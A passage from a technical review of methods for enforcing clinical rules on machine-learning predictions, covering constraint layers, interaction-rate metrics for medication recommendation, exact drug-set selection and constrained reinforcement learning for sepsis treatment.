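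Ahmed and colleagues' semantic probabilistic layer (SPL) is closer to a mask. It gives each forbidden combination of outputs a probability of exactly zero and rescales the rest, which makes random draws and thresholds safe as well. To avoid listing every combination, the layer represents the model's probabilities and the rules as circuits of additions and multiplications that share intermediate results. These circuits can become very large. Ahmed and colleagues give a size of 10¹⁰ for the rules about valid paths on a 12 × 12 Warcraft map.

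With *CCN+*, Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues aim to make any neural network "compliant by design". According to Konathala and colleagues, it adjusts each prediction to stay within an interval the rules permit, but it needs a separate yes-or-no output for every possible value, which makes it slow on large problems.

### What the tests found

Konathala and colleagues tested CASPER on pathfinding, sums of handwritten digits and sudoku. Their paper opens with the example of a system that must never prescribe contraindicated drugs together, but it includes no experiment on patient records.

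In the pathfinding test, the network is given a Warcraft map and predicts the lowest-weight route from one corner to the opposite one. CASPER's rules require the route to be connected and to reach the destination.

| | 12 × 12: valid | 12 × 12: cheapest | 30 × 30: valid | 30 × 30: cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | Timed out | Timed out |
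| SPL | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |
| CASPER | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |
| CASPER added after training | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| CASPER removed after training | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |

CASPER was the only method that produced valid paths for every large map, but about 88% of those paths were suboptimal. A clinical model could similarly satisfy every rule and still usually select a treatment that is not the best available.

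Adding the layer to a finished network achieved almost the same results as training with it. A network trained with the layer also performed poorly once the researchers removed it. Based on its own experiments with projection, *Only Project Once* (2026) suggests this happens because the layer repairs violations during training, so the network has little pressure to learn the rule. A hospital that bypassed such a layer to save time would lose most of the protection it provides.

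SPL's timeout on the smaller maps is weaker evidence than it seems. Ahmed and colleagues had reported 100% valid paths and 78.2% exact matches for SPL on 12 × 12 maps. Konathala and colleagues allowed five seconds per training example and wrote the path rules differently, so SPL's task differed between the two papers.

In the test on sums, CASPER handled 1,024 digits, while the other exact methods timed out at 16. CASPER guarantees that the predicted total matches the predicted digits, even if the network has misread some of them. A classifier that reads 99.5% of digits correctly would read all 1,024 correctly only about 0.6% of the time.

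On sudoku, CASPER completed 66.0% of boards correctly, compared with 25.2% for the best scalable alternative. After a conventional solver corrected the boards, the figures were 84.7% and 81.0%, which suggests that a slower exact method can provide much of the same benefit.

*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) also found an advantage for exact methods, though it did not test CASPER. It compared CCN+ with a solver that changes as few outputs as possible to satisfy the rules, using artificial tasks with yes-or-no outputs. At the difficulty where the ordinary network did worst, the solver raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and CCN+ raised it by 1.0. With the most rules, the solver still raised accuracy by 1.6 points, while CCN+ lowered it by 1.6, though this drop was small relative to its margin of error.

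A network that was not given the rules performed best. It predicted each output from the ones before it, learned the rules from the examples, and violated them in about 1% of cases or fewer at three of the difficulty levels. But Buleshnyi and colleagues made every training example obey the rules. Hospital records often contradict the rules, so this result may not apply to them. The path, sum and sudoku tests have the same limitation, since their correct answers also obey the rules.

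Clinical rules also differ from most of these tests in that they apply only to certain patients. When Buleshnyi and colleagues divided the inputs into regions with different rules, an ordinary network became less accurate and broke the rules more often.

### An override or a prior

In the 2020 hypotension task, the OC-BNN still broke a rule at 13.6% of the sampled points. A few lines of code would have reduced this to zero by predicting treatment whenever the patient had signs of failing kidneys, or high lactate with low bicarbonate, and using the network's prediction otherwise. The eight features included every measurement used in these rules. Yang and colleagues compared the OC-BNN only with an ordinary Bayesian network and did not test such an override.

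When a rule permits only one action, an override is the same as a mask. If engineers added the override to both networks, the two would make identical predictions for everyone in the constrained region. Any advantage of the prior would then have to appear outside that region or in the uncertainty estimates.

A constrained prior may behave more sensibly than an override near the boundary. Suppose a patient has low bicarbonate and the rule defines high lactate as above 2.2 millimoles per litre. At a lactate of 2.1, an ordinary network might give treatment a probability of 0.20. If the next blood test shows 2.3, the override raises this to 1, although the two readings may differ only by measurement error. A constrained prior can make the probability rise gradually as lactate approaches the threshold. In a one-dimensional simulation by Yang and colleagues, the range of plausible predictions narrowed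 smoothly near the constrained region. But a gradual change can also extend a rule to patients it should not cover, as their two-dimensional example showed.

The other possible advantage of an OC-BNN is that it can still express uncertainty. When only one action is permitted, a mask gives it a probability of 1, whether the network originally gave it 0.95 or 0.02. The sampled networks in an OC-BNN can still give different probabilities, and their average reflects this. *Constraint-Aware Neurosymbolic Uncertainty Quantification with Bayesian Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise argues that existing layers for hard constraints lack a principled way to express uncertainty. A simpler partial remedy is to store the network's original probability next to the masked one.

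The published experiments can't show whether either advantage holds for real patients. The 2020 paper reports accuracy over all test rows, so the OC-BNN's lower accuracy could have come from inside the region, where labels may be wrong, or from outside, where the prior may have made predictions worse. A useful study would add the same override to both networks and compare them on real patients just outside the region, with clinicians judging the right action. It would also check whether the OC-BNN is wrong more often when its predictions are more uncertain.

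Dai and colleagues object to applying rules only after a model has made its prediction, because this makes decisions harder to audit and prevents the rules from guiding what evidence the system gathers. Recording both the original and the corrected prediction would address much of the auditing concern, but not the problem of missing evidence, such as a lactate test that nobody ordered. Still, when a rule is reliable and the record contains the data needed to apply it, overriding the prediction is better than relying on the OC-BNN's prior, because the override guarantees compliance while the prior only makes it likely and can at most supplement the override.

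### When every permitted action has weak support

A mask can make a poor option look like a confident recommendation. Suppose the model gives another patient with low blood pressure these probabilities:

| | No action | Fluids | Vasopressor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mask | 0.970 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| After the mask | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The mask multiplied each treatment's probability by about 33. Fluids now have a probability of 50%, but their lead over the combination comes from an original difference of half a percentage point. A few records could have produced that difference. CASPER would also choose fluids.

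The model may have favoured no action because the rule lacks an exception that this patient needs, or because staff overlooked similar patients, in which case the records contain little guidance on which treatment to choose. The masked probabilities look the same in both cases.

The safest response is often to abstain, which means making no recommendation and referring the case to a clinician. A simple way to decide when to abstain is to check Z, the total probability of the permitted actions before the mask is applied. Z is 0.50 for the earlier patient and 0.03 for this one, so a system that abstains when Z is below 0.10 would refer only this patient. Xu and colleagues add −log Z as a penalty during training, so Z can also serve as a warning when the model is in use.

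A low Z shows that the model's predictions conflict with the rule, but a high Z does not show that the data support the recommendation, because neural networks can make confident predictions about patients unlike any in their training data. An OC-BNN makes this problem worse because its prior is designed to raise Z in the constrained region, even if no record there shows which treatment works. A hospital using such a prior would need a separate check, such as counting how many similar patients received the proposed treatment.

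Researchers usually assess abstention by coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. If a system answers 800 of 1,000 cases and makes 16 errors, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%. Reporting only selective risk would favour a system that almost never answers.

Coverage and selective risk can both change with the way staff write their notes. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) tests rules for when a diagnostic agent should stop ordering tests and give an answer. When the researchers removed diagnosis names from the patients' initial descriptions, one rule's coverage fell by 1.8 percentage points. Its selective risk rose by an estimated 1.5 points, although this increase could have been due to chance.

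If the system abstains in an emergency and displays nothing for a patient with a mean arterial pressure of 58, the staff may do nothing, which the rule forbids. The system should therefore display a message that the rule requires treatment and that the model cannot reliably select a treatment.

Sometimes the rules leave no permitted action. In the stroke registry, the mask removes treatment with antiplatelet drugs alone for patients with a history of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and removes anticoagulants for those with severe kidney failure. A patient with both conditions loses both options. If every action is masked, the program in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* forces a conservative fallback action. That keeps a simulation running, but when treating a real patient, the doctor needs to know that the rules conflict.

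## Choosing a set of drugs that do not interact dangerously

A mask can remove a drug that is unsafe for a particular patient, but an interaction involves two drugs that may each be safe alone. Warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the pair in the earlier example, would both pass a check applied to one drug at a time. When a model predicts a whole prescription, the constraint therefore has to apply to the whole set of drugs.

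The number of drug pairs grows faster than the number of drugs. Five drugs form 10 pairs, and 27 drugs form 351. *From Scores to Safe Sets* (Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) used MIMIC-III records to study predictions of about 27 drugs per patient from a list of 151. Its interaction data flag 1,425 of the 11,325 possible pairs, about one in eight, so a random set of 27 drugs would contain about 44 flagged pairs. Researchers therefore usually try to limit interactions rather than forbid all of them, while staying close to what doctors prescribed.

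### The DDI rate and Jaccard similarity

The drug-drug interaction (DDI) rate is the share of pairs in a set that an interaction database flags. For a set of k drugs,

DDI rate = flagged pairs / (k(k − 1)/2).

Jaccard similarity compares the predicted set, P, with the set in the patient's record, R:

J = |P ∩ R| / |P ∪ R|.

Suppose a model predicts four drugs, and one of the six possible pairs is flagged as interacting. The drug-drug interaction (DDI) rate is 1/6, or about 17%. The Jaccard similarity, J, is the number of drugs that are in both the predicted set and the set the patient received, divided by the number that are in at least one of them. If the patient received five drugs, three of which the model predicted, the two sets contain six different drugs and J is 3/6, or 0.5.

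The DDI rate differs from a violation rate. If a constraint forbade every flagged pair, a prescription with even one such pair would violate it, and most large prescriptions would do so.

Because the DDI rate is the share of drug pairs that are flagged, a model can also lower it by adding drugs. A set of 10 drugs with five flagged pairs has a rate of 11.1%. Adding three drugs that create no new flagged pairs lowers the rate to 6.4%, although the patient still gets all five flagged pairs. A study that reports the rate should also report the size of the sets and the number of flagged pairs.

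### Penalising interactions during training

A training penalty can also discourage interactions, but developers have to choose a weight high enough to stop the model from predicting flagged pairs and low enough that it still predicts the drugs patients need. SafeDrug, a 2021 model that also learns from the molecular structure of drugs, made the penalty adjustable. MoleRec, a 2023 model, changes the weight gradually during training.

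Li, Pan and Qi (2026), in *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization*, adjust the weight according to the DDI rate of the sets that their model predicts. The method has four steps:

1. Train the model without a penalty, then measure the DDI rate of its predicted sets on one hospital stay per training patient.
2. Set a target, ε, at 90% of that rate.
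3. Train for one pass through the data with the loss: prediction loss + λ(R − ε).
4. Measure the DDI rate of the predicted sets again. Raise λ if the rate is above the target, lower it if the rate is below, and return to step 3.

R is a smooth version of the DDI rate. A drug is either in a predicted set or out of it, so the true rate changes in jumps that training cannot follow. Li and colleagues instead give each drug j a weight q_j between 0 and 1, which equals 0.5 when the drug's probability is at the cut-off for inclusion. Then

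R = Σ D_jk q_j q_k / Σ q_j q_k,

where both sums run over all pairs, and D_jk is 1 for a flagged pair and 0 for any other.

R can fall while the predicted sets stay the same. With their cut-off of 0.3, lowering the probabilities of two interacting drugs from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces R but leaves both drugs in the set. Step 4 therefore uses the predicted sets themselves.

They compared this rule with fixed weights, starting each time from the same trained model. These are the results on MIMIC-IV:

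| Penalty weight, λ | DDI rate | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 5.74% | 0.4995 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 5.28% | 0.4985 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 4.91% | 0.4975 |
| Fixed at 1 | 5.95% | 0.5015 |
| Adaptive | 5.22% | 0.4988 |

The adaptive rule reduced the DDI rate by 9% compared with no penalty and hardly changed the Jaccard score. A fixed weight of 0.1 reduced the rate further, and it did slightly better than the adaptive rule on the study's two other databases, from hospitals in Chicago and Salzburg. Adapting the weight is mainly useful because it avoids a search for a good fixed value. A fixed weight of 1 was apparently too strong. In every run with that weight, the selection procedure, which limits how much accuracy and set size may change, returned to the model from before the penalty.

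The target has no clinical basis, because it depends on how the model behaved before the penalty. It would be 18% for a model with an initial rate of 20%, and 4.5% for one with an initial rate of 5%.

The method also can't guarantee that the set contains no dangerous pairs. The penalty trains only the last stage of the model, which can change a drug's odds by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. With a cut-off of 0.3, a drug stays in the set if the earlier stages give it a probability above 0.76, however many interactions it causes. Among MIMIC-IV patients whose previous prescription had at least 11 drug classes, the final model predicted about 28 classes per patient, with an average of 29 flagged pairs.

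### Choosing the whole set at once

A program can also limit interactions after training, when it turns the model's scores into a set. Suppose it has to choose three of these six drugs without any flagged pair, and drug A interacts with B, C and D:

| Drug | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The three highest-scoring drugs are A, B and C, but A interacts with both of the others. Pairwise repair goes through the conflicting pairs and removes the lower-scoring drug from each, so it drops B and then C. It can't replace them with D, which also interacts with A, so it adds E and F, for a total score of 1.20. The best permitted set is B, C and D, with a total of 2.25. Pairwise repair misses this set because A scores higher than B, C or D individually, even though keeping A rules out all three.

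In this example, removing the drug with the most conflicts first finds the best set. Drug A has two conflicts in the initial set, while B and C have one each, so the program removes A and adds D.

This rule fails if B, C and D score only 0.30, 0.25 and 0.22. The program still removes A and ends with B, C and D, for a total of 0.77, although A, E and F would total 1.20. Swapping one drug at a time doesn't improve the result, because A interacts with whichever two drugs remain.

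Agarwal and colleagues avoid both mistakes by choosing all the drugs together. Let s_i be the model's score for drug i, and let x_i be 1 if the drug is in the set and 0 otherwise. For each flagged pair, y_ij records whether both drugs are in the set. The program then solves this problem:

maximise Σ s_i x_i, subject to

- Σ x_i = K
- Σ y_ij ≤ B
- y_ij ≥ x_i + x_j − 1, y_ij ≤ x_i and y_ij ≤ x_j for every flagged pair.

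K is the number of drugs in the model's original prediction, and B is the largest number of flagged pairs allowed. The last line makes y_ij equal to 1 exactly when the set contains both drug i and drug j, so the sum in the second line counts the flagged pairs. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the total being maximised is the expected number of drugs that match the patient's record.

This is a mixed-integer linear program. Existing software can solve such problems and prove that no better solution exists, although the time needed can grow exponentially in the worst case. With 151 drugs and 1,425 flagged pairs, the software found a provably best set for every patient. The paper leaves the running time for longer drug lists to future work.

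### What exact selection gains

The MIMIC-III experiment compared the exact method with three kinds of repair. All used the same scores from FLAME, a language-model-based system, and returned the same number of drugs for each patient. The table gives the Jaccard similarity on the test patients. The second column shows how many flagged pairs each limit allows in a set of 27 drugs.

| Limit on DDI rate | Pairs allowed | Pairwise repair | Most conflicts first | Most conflicts first, then swaps | Exact |
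|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 48 | 0.4107 | 0.4155 | 0.4186 | 0.4207 |
| 10% | 35 | 0.3920 | 0.4035 | 0.4062 | 0.4112 |
| 8% | 28 | 0.3790 | 0.3937 | 0.3963 | 0.4027 |

The exact method scored highest at every limit. At the strictest limit, it scored 0.4027 and the strongest repair method scored 0.3963 (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.0049 to 0.0078). According to the paper's counts of correct drugs, the exact method matched the record on about one more drug for every six patients than the strongest repair method did, and on about two more for every three patients than pairwise repair did.

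Jiang and colleagues also use pairwise repair to remove interacting drugs in their system of language-model agents. Their program starts from at most 30 drugs, so solving the problem exactly should be practical there too.

Tightening the limit reduced agreement with the records, and a better selection method could recover only part of the loss. Between the loosest and strictest limits, Jaccard fell by 0.018 with the exact method and by 0.032 with pairwise repair. Part of this loss is unavoidable because the recorded prescriptions contain flagged pairs. Separating a pair that a doctor prescribed lowers the score, even if doing so would have been safer.

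Fixing the number of drugs makes the comparison fair, but it means the program has to add a drug each time it removes one. At the strictest limit, the exact method replaced about 3.4 drugs per patient, and on average only 0.8 of the replacements were in the patient's record. In a hospital, it would often be better to remove a drug without replacing it than to add one merely because it interacts with few others.

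Exact selection also can't correct poor scores, and scores are poorest for rare drugs. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested FLAME on MIMIC-III and found an average Jaccard score of 59% for the most often prescribed quarter of drugs and 8% for the least often prescribed quarter. If a patient needs a rare drug that interacts with a common one, the common drug will probably score higher, so the program will tend to drop the rare one.

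### What a flagged pair means

Most of these studies take their list of interactions from TWOSIDES, a database built from reports of suspected side effects. It links a pair of drugs to a side effect that appears unusually often in reports about patients taking both. The drugs may not be the cause. For example, many patients who take a diuretic with another heart drug have heart failure, which causes breathlessness whatever they take. *IngMamba* (Fan, Li and Zhu, 2026) warns that the database shares the biases of its reports and does not cover undocumented interactions. A low DDI rate therefore shows only that a model avoids the listed interactions.

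Doctors often prescribe flagged pairs. Kang and colleagues report a DDI rate of 8.26% for the real prescriptions in MIMIC-III and 7.89% for those in MIMIC-IV. The MIMIC-III prescriptions average about 20 drugs each, so that rate amounts to roughly 15 flagged pairs per patient. In *HEM-Med*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a rate of about 11.66% in the eICU database, which covers many hospitals across the United States. A model that copied every MIMIC-III prescription would have a perfect Jaccard score of 1 and a DDI rate of 8.26%.

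Some flagged drug pairs are mistakes, some are harmless, and some are deliberate combinations that staff monitor, but the drug-drug interaction (DDI) rate counts them all equally. It also ignores doses and sometimes timing. In the Chicago data that Li and colleagues used, a patient's set includes every prescription whose dates overlap with the hospital stay, so a drug stopped on Monday can form a flagged pair with one started on Friday.

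Chok, Kim and colleagues (2025) left the DDI rate out of the main results in *HiRef* because, they argue, TWOSIDES relies on statistical associations, many of its flagged pairs appear in real prescriptions, and a model trained to avoid those pairs may become less accurate. The objection is reasonable, but the omission also favoured their model. The appendix reports DDI rates of 7.8% for HiRef and 6.2% for SafeDrug on MIMIC-III, and 9.2% and 6.6% on MIMIC-IV.

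The fact that doctors prescribe two drugs together is also only weak evidence that the combination is safe. In the study by Edrees and colleagues, reviewers judged almost none of the high-priority overrides appropriate. If a hospital routinely prescribes a harmful combination, the combination will look normal in its records.

A low DDI rate can be equally misleading, because a model can avoid interactions by recommending the wrong drugs. Kang and colleagues tested 15 systems on MIMIC-III, and GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI that was not trained on the task, had the lowest rate, at 6.0%. But its Jaccard score was only 24%, about half that of SafeDrug.

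Comparing rates between papers is also risky because research teams filter TWOSIDES differently. Chok and colleagues kept 40 types of side effect. Fan and colleagues kept 60, dropped rarely reported pairs, and then kept at most 1,000 of the remaining pairs. The same prescription could therefore have a different DDI rate in each study.

### Other ways to measure interactions

Chok and colleagues also report a version that gives more weight to flagged pairs with a higher confidence score in TWOSIDES. On MIMIC-III, this barely changed the order of the 11 models they compared, with only two neighbours changing places. The score also measures confidence that two drugs are associated with a side effect, not how badly the side effect harms patients. A doctor might accept a well-documented risk of nausea but not a less certain risk of a fatal heart rhythm.

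Chok and colleagues also report a measure that counts a flagged pair only if it never appears in the test patients' real prescriptions. The scores are very low. If this measure uses the same denominator as the DDI rate, doctors had prescribed more than 99% of the flagged pairs that the model predicted on MIMIC-III. But a pair prescribed to just one patient is no longer counted for any patient. The measure also excludes more pairs as the data grow, because a larger set of prescriptions contains more combinations. The model's DDI rate was higher on the much larger MIMIC-IV than on MIMIC-III, but its score on this measure was about half as high.

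Xiao and colleagues combine severity with common practice. When their program selects a set, it subtracts a penalty for each interacting pair of drugs u and v, proportional to

severity(u, v) × (1 − ρ(u, v)),

where ρ reflects how often doctors give the two drugs together. If the severity is 0.8, a rare combination with ρ = 0.1 has a penalty of 0.72, and a common one with ρ = 0.9 has a penalty of 0.08. This discount is sensible if doctors combine the drugs because they know how to manage the risk. If they do it out of habit, the discount weakens the rule exactly where the records are wrong. A safer approach would be to let clinicians decide which common pairs deserve a lower penalty.

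Xiao and colleagues also summarise each model in one number by multiplying its average accuracy score by (1 − DDI rate). With this formula, a model with a DDI rate of 10% ties with one at 5% if its accuracy score is about 5.6% higher. The formula includes no clinical justification for this trade-off, so reporting accuracy and DDI rate separately is more informative.

Contraindications need a separate check, because a set with no flagged pairs can still contain a drug that is dangerous for that patient. Jiang and colleagues built a system that checks for both drug-drug interactions and contraindications. On 100 MIMIC-IV hospital stays, it had a drug-drug interaction rate of 1.7%, 77.5% lower than SafeDrug's.

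The system also filters drugs by those interaction rules, so its results on the separate lists for older adults are stronger evidence than its results on the rules themselves. It triggered 61% fewer warnings from the Beers Criteria and 58% fewer from STOPP than RETAIN, an older model with no interaction penalty. It also recommended more of the treatments on the START list, so the drop in warnings was not simply due to leaving drugs out.

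Many studies also predict classes of drugs rather than individual drugs, which can make interaction checks wrong. They use a level of the World Health Organization's classification at which warfarin and low-dose aspirin share one code, for antithrombotic drugs. Taking both increases the risk of bleeding, but a check for interacting pairs of codes misses this because the predicted set contains only one code. False alarms can also occur, because a database may flag two classes when a drug in one interacts with a drug in the other, even if the patient receives different drugs from those classes.

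Fan and colleagues translate each prediction into active ingredients and check every pair of ingredients for interactions. Their model's drug-drug interaction (DDI) rate was 9.5% at the level of drug classes and 20.6% at the level of ingredients. A larger share of ingredient pairs than class pairs is flagged, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the prescriptions are twice as dangerous. The model still predicts classes, so the check may include ingredients that the patient would never receive. Ingredient checks will be most useful with models that predict specific drugs.

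### Keeping the DDI rate as a warning

Despite these faults, the DDI rate is worth reporting. It is easy to calculate, needs no panel of clinicians, and allows a fair comparison between models that share the same drug list and interaction data. It is most informative alongside the rate for real prescriptions. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, the language model GPT-5-mini had a rate of 11.6% on MIMIC-III, well above the doctors' 8.26%. The gap is a reason to check the drug pairs responsible, though it doesn't prove that the model's recommendations are dangerous.

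The drug-drug interaction (DDI) rate can also reveal problems that accuracy scores miss. On MIMIC-IV, the RAREMed model had an average DDI rate of 14.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 10.8 percentage points, while its Jaccard score was among the best and barely varied between runs. Either at least one run recommended far more interacting drugs than the others, or the published figure is a misprint.

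Using the rate as a target is harder to justify, because a model can reach it by removing harmless pairs and keeping a lethal one. A hospital could instead treat the most dangerous interactions separately. Exact selection makes this fairly easy, because each rule becomes another line in the problem:

| Clinical rule | Added constraint |
|---|---|
| Never give drugs i and j together | x_i + x_j ≤ 1 |
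| Give them together only with monitoring | x_i + x_j ≤ 1 + z |
| Never give drug i to this patient | x_i = 0 |
| Limit all other interactions by severity | Σ w_ij y_ij ≤ B |

z is 1 if the plan includes the required monitoring and 0 otherwise, and w_ij is the severity of an interaction. The second line covers the warfarin example, where the monitoring is clotting tests. Clinicians would still have to decide which pairs belong in each row, and the program would need an up-to-date list of everything the patient takes, including drugs started before the hospital stay.

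The requirement to choose exactly K drugs would also have to change, because strict rules might leave too few permitted drugs or force the program to add unnecessary ones. The program could instead choose at most K drugs and subtract a fixed amount, such as 0.3, from each drug's score. A drug that scores below 0.3 would then lower the total, so the program would leave it out, even if that meant choosing fewer than K drugs.

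## Treatment policies over time: data support and clinical rules in sepsis care

Choosing a safe set of drugs is a single decision, but a patient with sepsis needs a new decision every few hours, and each one affects the next. Fluids may raise the patient's blood pressure now and make more fluid dangerous later. Reinforcement learning trains a model to choose a whole course of treatment based on its outcome. Offline reinforcement learning does this from past records, without trying any treatment on a patient.

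### States, actions and values

For the patient with a mean arterial pressure of 58 and raised lactate, the state is all the information the model has at that moment, including vital signs, laboratory results and often a summary of earlier readings and treatments. The action is the treatment over the next interval, usually four hours. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses 25 actions, combining five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state.

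The reward is a number that scores the outcome, in a simple version 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward if a patient in state s receives action a and the policy makes every later decision. With this simple reward, the value is the patient's probability of survival. If fluids have a value of 0.82 and a vasopressor has a value of 0.85, a policy that maximises value chooses the vasopressor.

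The outcome may come days after the decision. Q-learning, the standard method, passes it back through the record one step at a time:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward during the interval, s′ is the patient's next state, and the maximum is over all actions available in s′. The discount γ, often 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. If a vasopressor brings the patient's pressure to 66, the value of giving it is 0.99 times the value of the best action at 66.

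### Why rare treatments look too good

The maximum in this formula is unreliable when some actions are rare. Suppose 80% of patients in a certain state survive whichever treatment they receive, and that staff gave fluids to 900 of them, a vasopressor to 95 and both to five. The recorded survival rates for fluids and a vasopressor will be close to 80%. But there is a 33% chance that all five patients who received both survived, which would give the combination a value of 1. The model would then recommend the treatment with the least evidence. The formula would also inflate the values of earlier decisions that lead to this state.

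If no patient in a given state received a treatment, the network must estimate its value from other kinds of patient. As Wanjari (2026) explains in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, a model that could experiment would correct a bad estimate by trying the treatment and getting a poor result. The error remains when the model learns only from fixed records. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) observe that maximising estimated value favours precisely the treatments whose value cannot be checked against the records.

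### Staying close to the records

One remedy is to allow only actions that clinicians took often enough in similar states. Sun and Tang do this with batch-constrained Q-learning, which estimates how likely clinicians were to choose each action and removes those below a threshold before taking the maximum. In the example above, a threshold of 5% would keep fluids (90%) and a vasopressor (9.5%) and remove the combination (0.5%).

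The main alternative keeps every action but lowers the value of unfamiliar ones. During training, conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data. Wanjari instead subtracts a penalty from the reward for each recorded case, based on how unfamiliar the case is. The penalty grows with the case's average distance from the ten most similar combinations of state and treatment. The most typical 30% of cases have no penalty.

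This penalty applies to treatments that patients actually received, so it also reduces the reward for correctly treating a rare condition. On sepsis decisions, it lowered overall agreement with clinicians from 68.7% to 64.2% but raised agreement over the last few decisions of each stay from 75.0% to 86.4%.

Implicit Q-learning, which Wanjari's method extends, avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions during training. It estimates the value of a patient's state from the better treatments that patients received in that state. It then trains the policy to imitate clinicians, giving extra weight to decisions whose estimated value was higher than the state's.

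### Why data support does not enforce a rule

All these remedies depend on how often clinicians took an action, and an action can be common but forbidden, or required but rare. The system built by Pei and colleagues makes both problems easy to calculate. A language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes eight actions at random, and a separate model selects the one that ranks highest, mainly by estimated value. If an action ranks above all others and the language model gives it a probability of p, the system chooses it with probability

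1 − (1 − p)⁸.

Suppose clinicians left 40% of patients with a blood pressure of 58 untreated, and the value model mistakenly ranks withholding treatment as the best option. The system would then withhold treatment 98% of the time, even if a rule forbids it. If a rule requires a treatment that only 1% of similar patients received, the system would choose it only 8% of the time, even when the model ranks it first. Limiting the policy to familiar actions protects patients from untested treatments, but it can also repeat clinicians' common mistakes and make the system unlikely to choose a rare treatment when a patient needs it.

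An output filter can enforce the rule, but it has to cover later decisions as well as the current one. If engineers train a policy without the filter and add it afterwards, the estimated values are still calculated as if forbidden actions will be available later. For example, waiting might look safe because the policy would later give a vasopressor dose that the filter will block. The maximum in the Q-learning formula should therefore include only permitted actions. If no permitted action has enough support in the records, a clinician should decide.

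### A budget for guideline breaches

*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026) adds clinical rules to a policy as a penalty. It uses 15,415 ICU stays from MIMIC-III and divides the first 72 hours into 18 decisions, each with nine possible actions. The reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death in hospital.

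Each decision costs 1 if it breaks a rule based on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guidelines, and 0 otherwise. If C̄ is a patient's average cost per decision, training minimises

ordinary loss + λ × (expected C̄ − 0.10).

The budget of 0.10 allows a breach in one decision out of ten. In the usual form of this method, the weight λ adapts to the breach rate during training, as Li and colleagues' interaction penalty does. If λ were fixed, the budget would have no effect, because it would only subtract the same constant from every policy's loss and leave the lowest-loss policy unchanged.

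The experiment compared two descriptions of the patient. One used only structured data, such as vital signs and laboratory results. The other added clinical notes and information about when staff took measurements and wrote notes, since staff monitor sicker patients more closely.

| | Guideline breaches | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7.9% | 0.528 |
| Structured data, no constraint | 18.2% | 0.591 |
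| Full description, no constraint | 13.1% | 0.679 |
| Structured data, constrained | 7.8% | 0.582 |
| Full description, constrained | 5.3% | 0.662 |

Both unconstrained policies broke the rules more often than clinicians did, even though they used implicit Q-learning, which is meant to stay close to clinical practice. The constraint removed more than half of their breaches and lowered the estimated value by only 0.009 and 0.017. If the percentages are shares of decisions, as the cost formula suggests, the best policy would break the rules about once per patient over 18 decisions, compared with 2.4 times without the constraint.

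This is still a soft constraint, and its budget allows more breaches than the clinicians committed. Because it limits only the average across patients, a policy could break a rule at every decision for 5% of patients, and never for anyone else, and still be well within the budget.

Some of the breaches may not be mistakes. The paper gives two examples of breaches: high-dose vasopressors before adequate fluids, and continued aggressive fluids after the patient has stabilised. Because the guideline panel only suggests giving fluids before vasopressors, the clinicians' 7.9% breach rate may include sound exceptions. The breach rates have no confidence intervals.

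A policy's rule-breach rate is easier to trust than its estimated value. Counting breaches requires only the patient's recorded state and the action the policy would choose there, while estimating its value also requires predicting how that action would have affected the patient. However, the recorded states resulted from clinicians' treatments, and the policy's own treatments could lead patients into states where it breaks rules more often.

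Some researchers base the cost on the patient's condition instead of the action. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts up to three violated clinical criteria at each decision, mainly high lactate. This cost can discourage a policy from letting patients deteriorate, but a patient who arrives with high lactate adds to it whatever treatment the policy chooses. It therefore does not measure whether the policy follows treatment rules.

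### Learning constraints from clinicians' behaviour

Writing a cost for every unsafe treatment is difficult, so Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, try to infer the cost from records. Their method works as follows:

1. Take clinicians' recorded treatments as examples of acceptable care.
2. Train a model to generate courses of treatment, and set it an unusually high target reward. Take the results as examples of unsafe care.
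3. Train a transformer to give the recorded courses a low cost and the generated ones a high cost.
4. Train a treatment policy that keeps this cost below a limit.

Clinicians gave vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 2.27% of cases. An existing policy without constraints recommended them in 7.44%, and the policy with the learned constraint never did. With the constraint, the share of recommendations that changed the dose by more than 0.75 from one step to the next fell from 21.00% to zero.

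The highest vasopressor dose given by Fang and colleagues' constrained policy was 0.11, and their paper gives 0.1 to 0.2 as the typical range. The policy could therefore barely reach a typical dose, let alone increase it for a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low. Fang and colleagues say the policy is not overly conservative, but they compare it with one that was trained on a handwritten cost and never gave a vasopressor.

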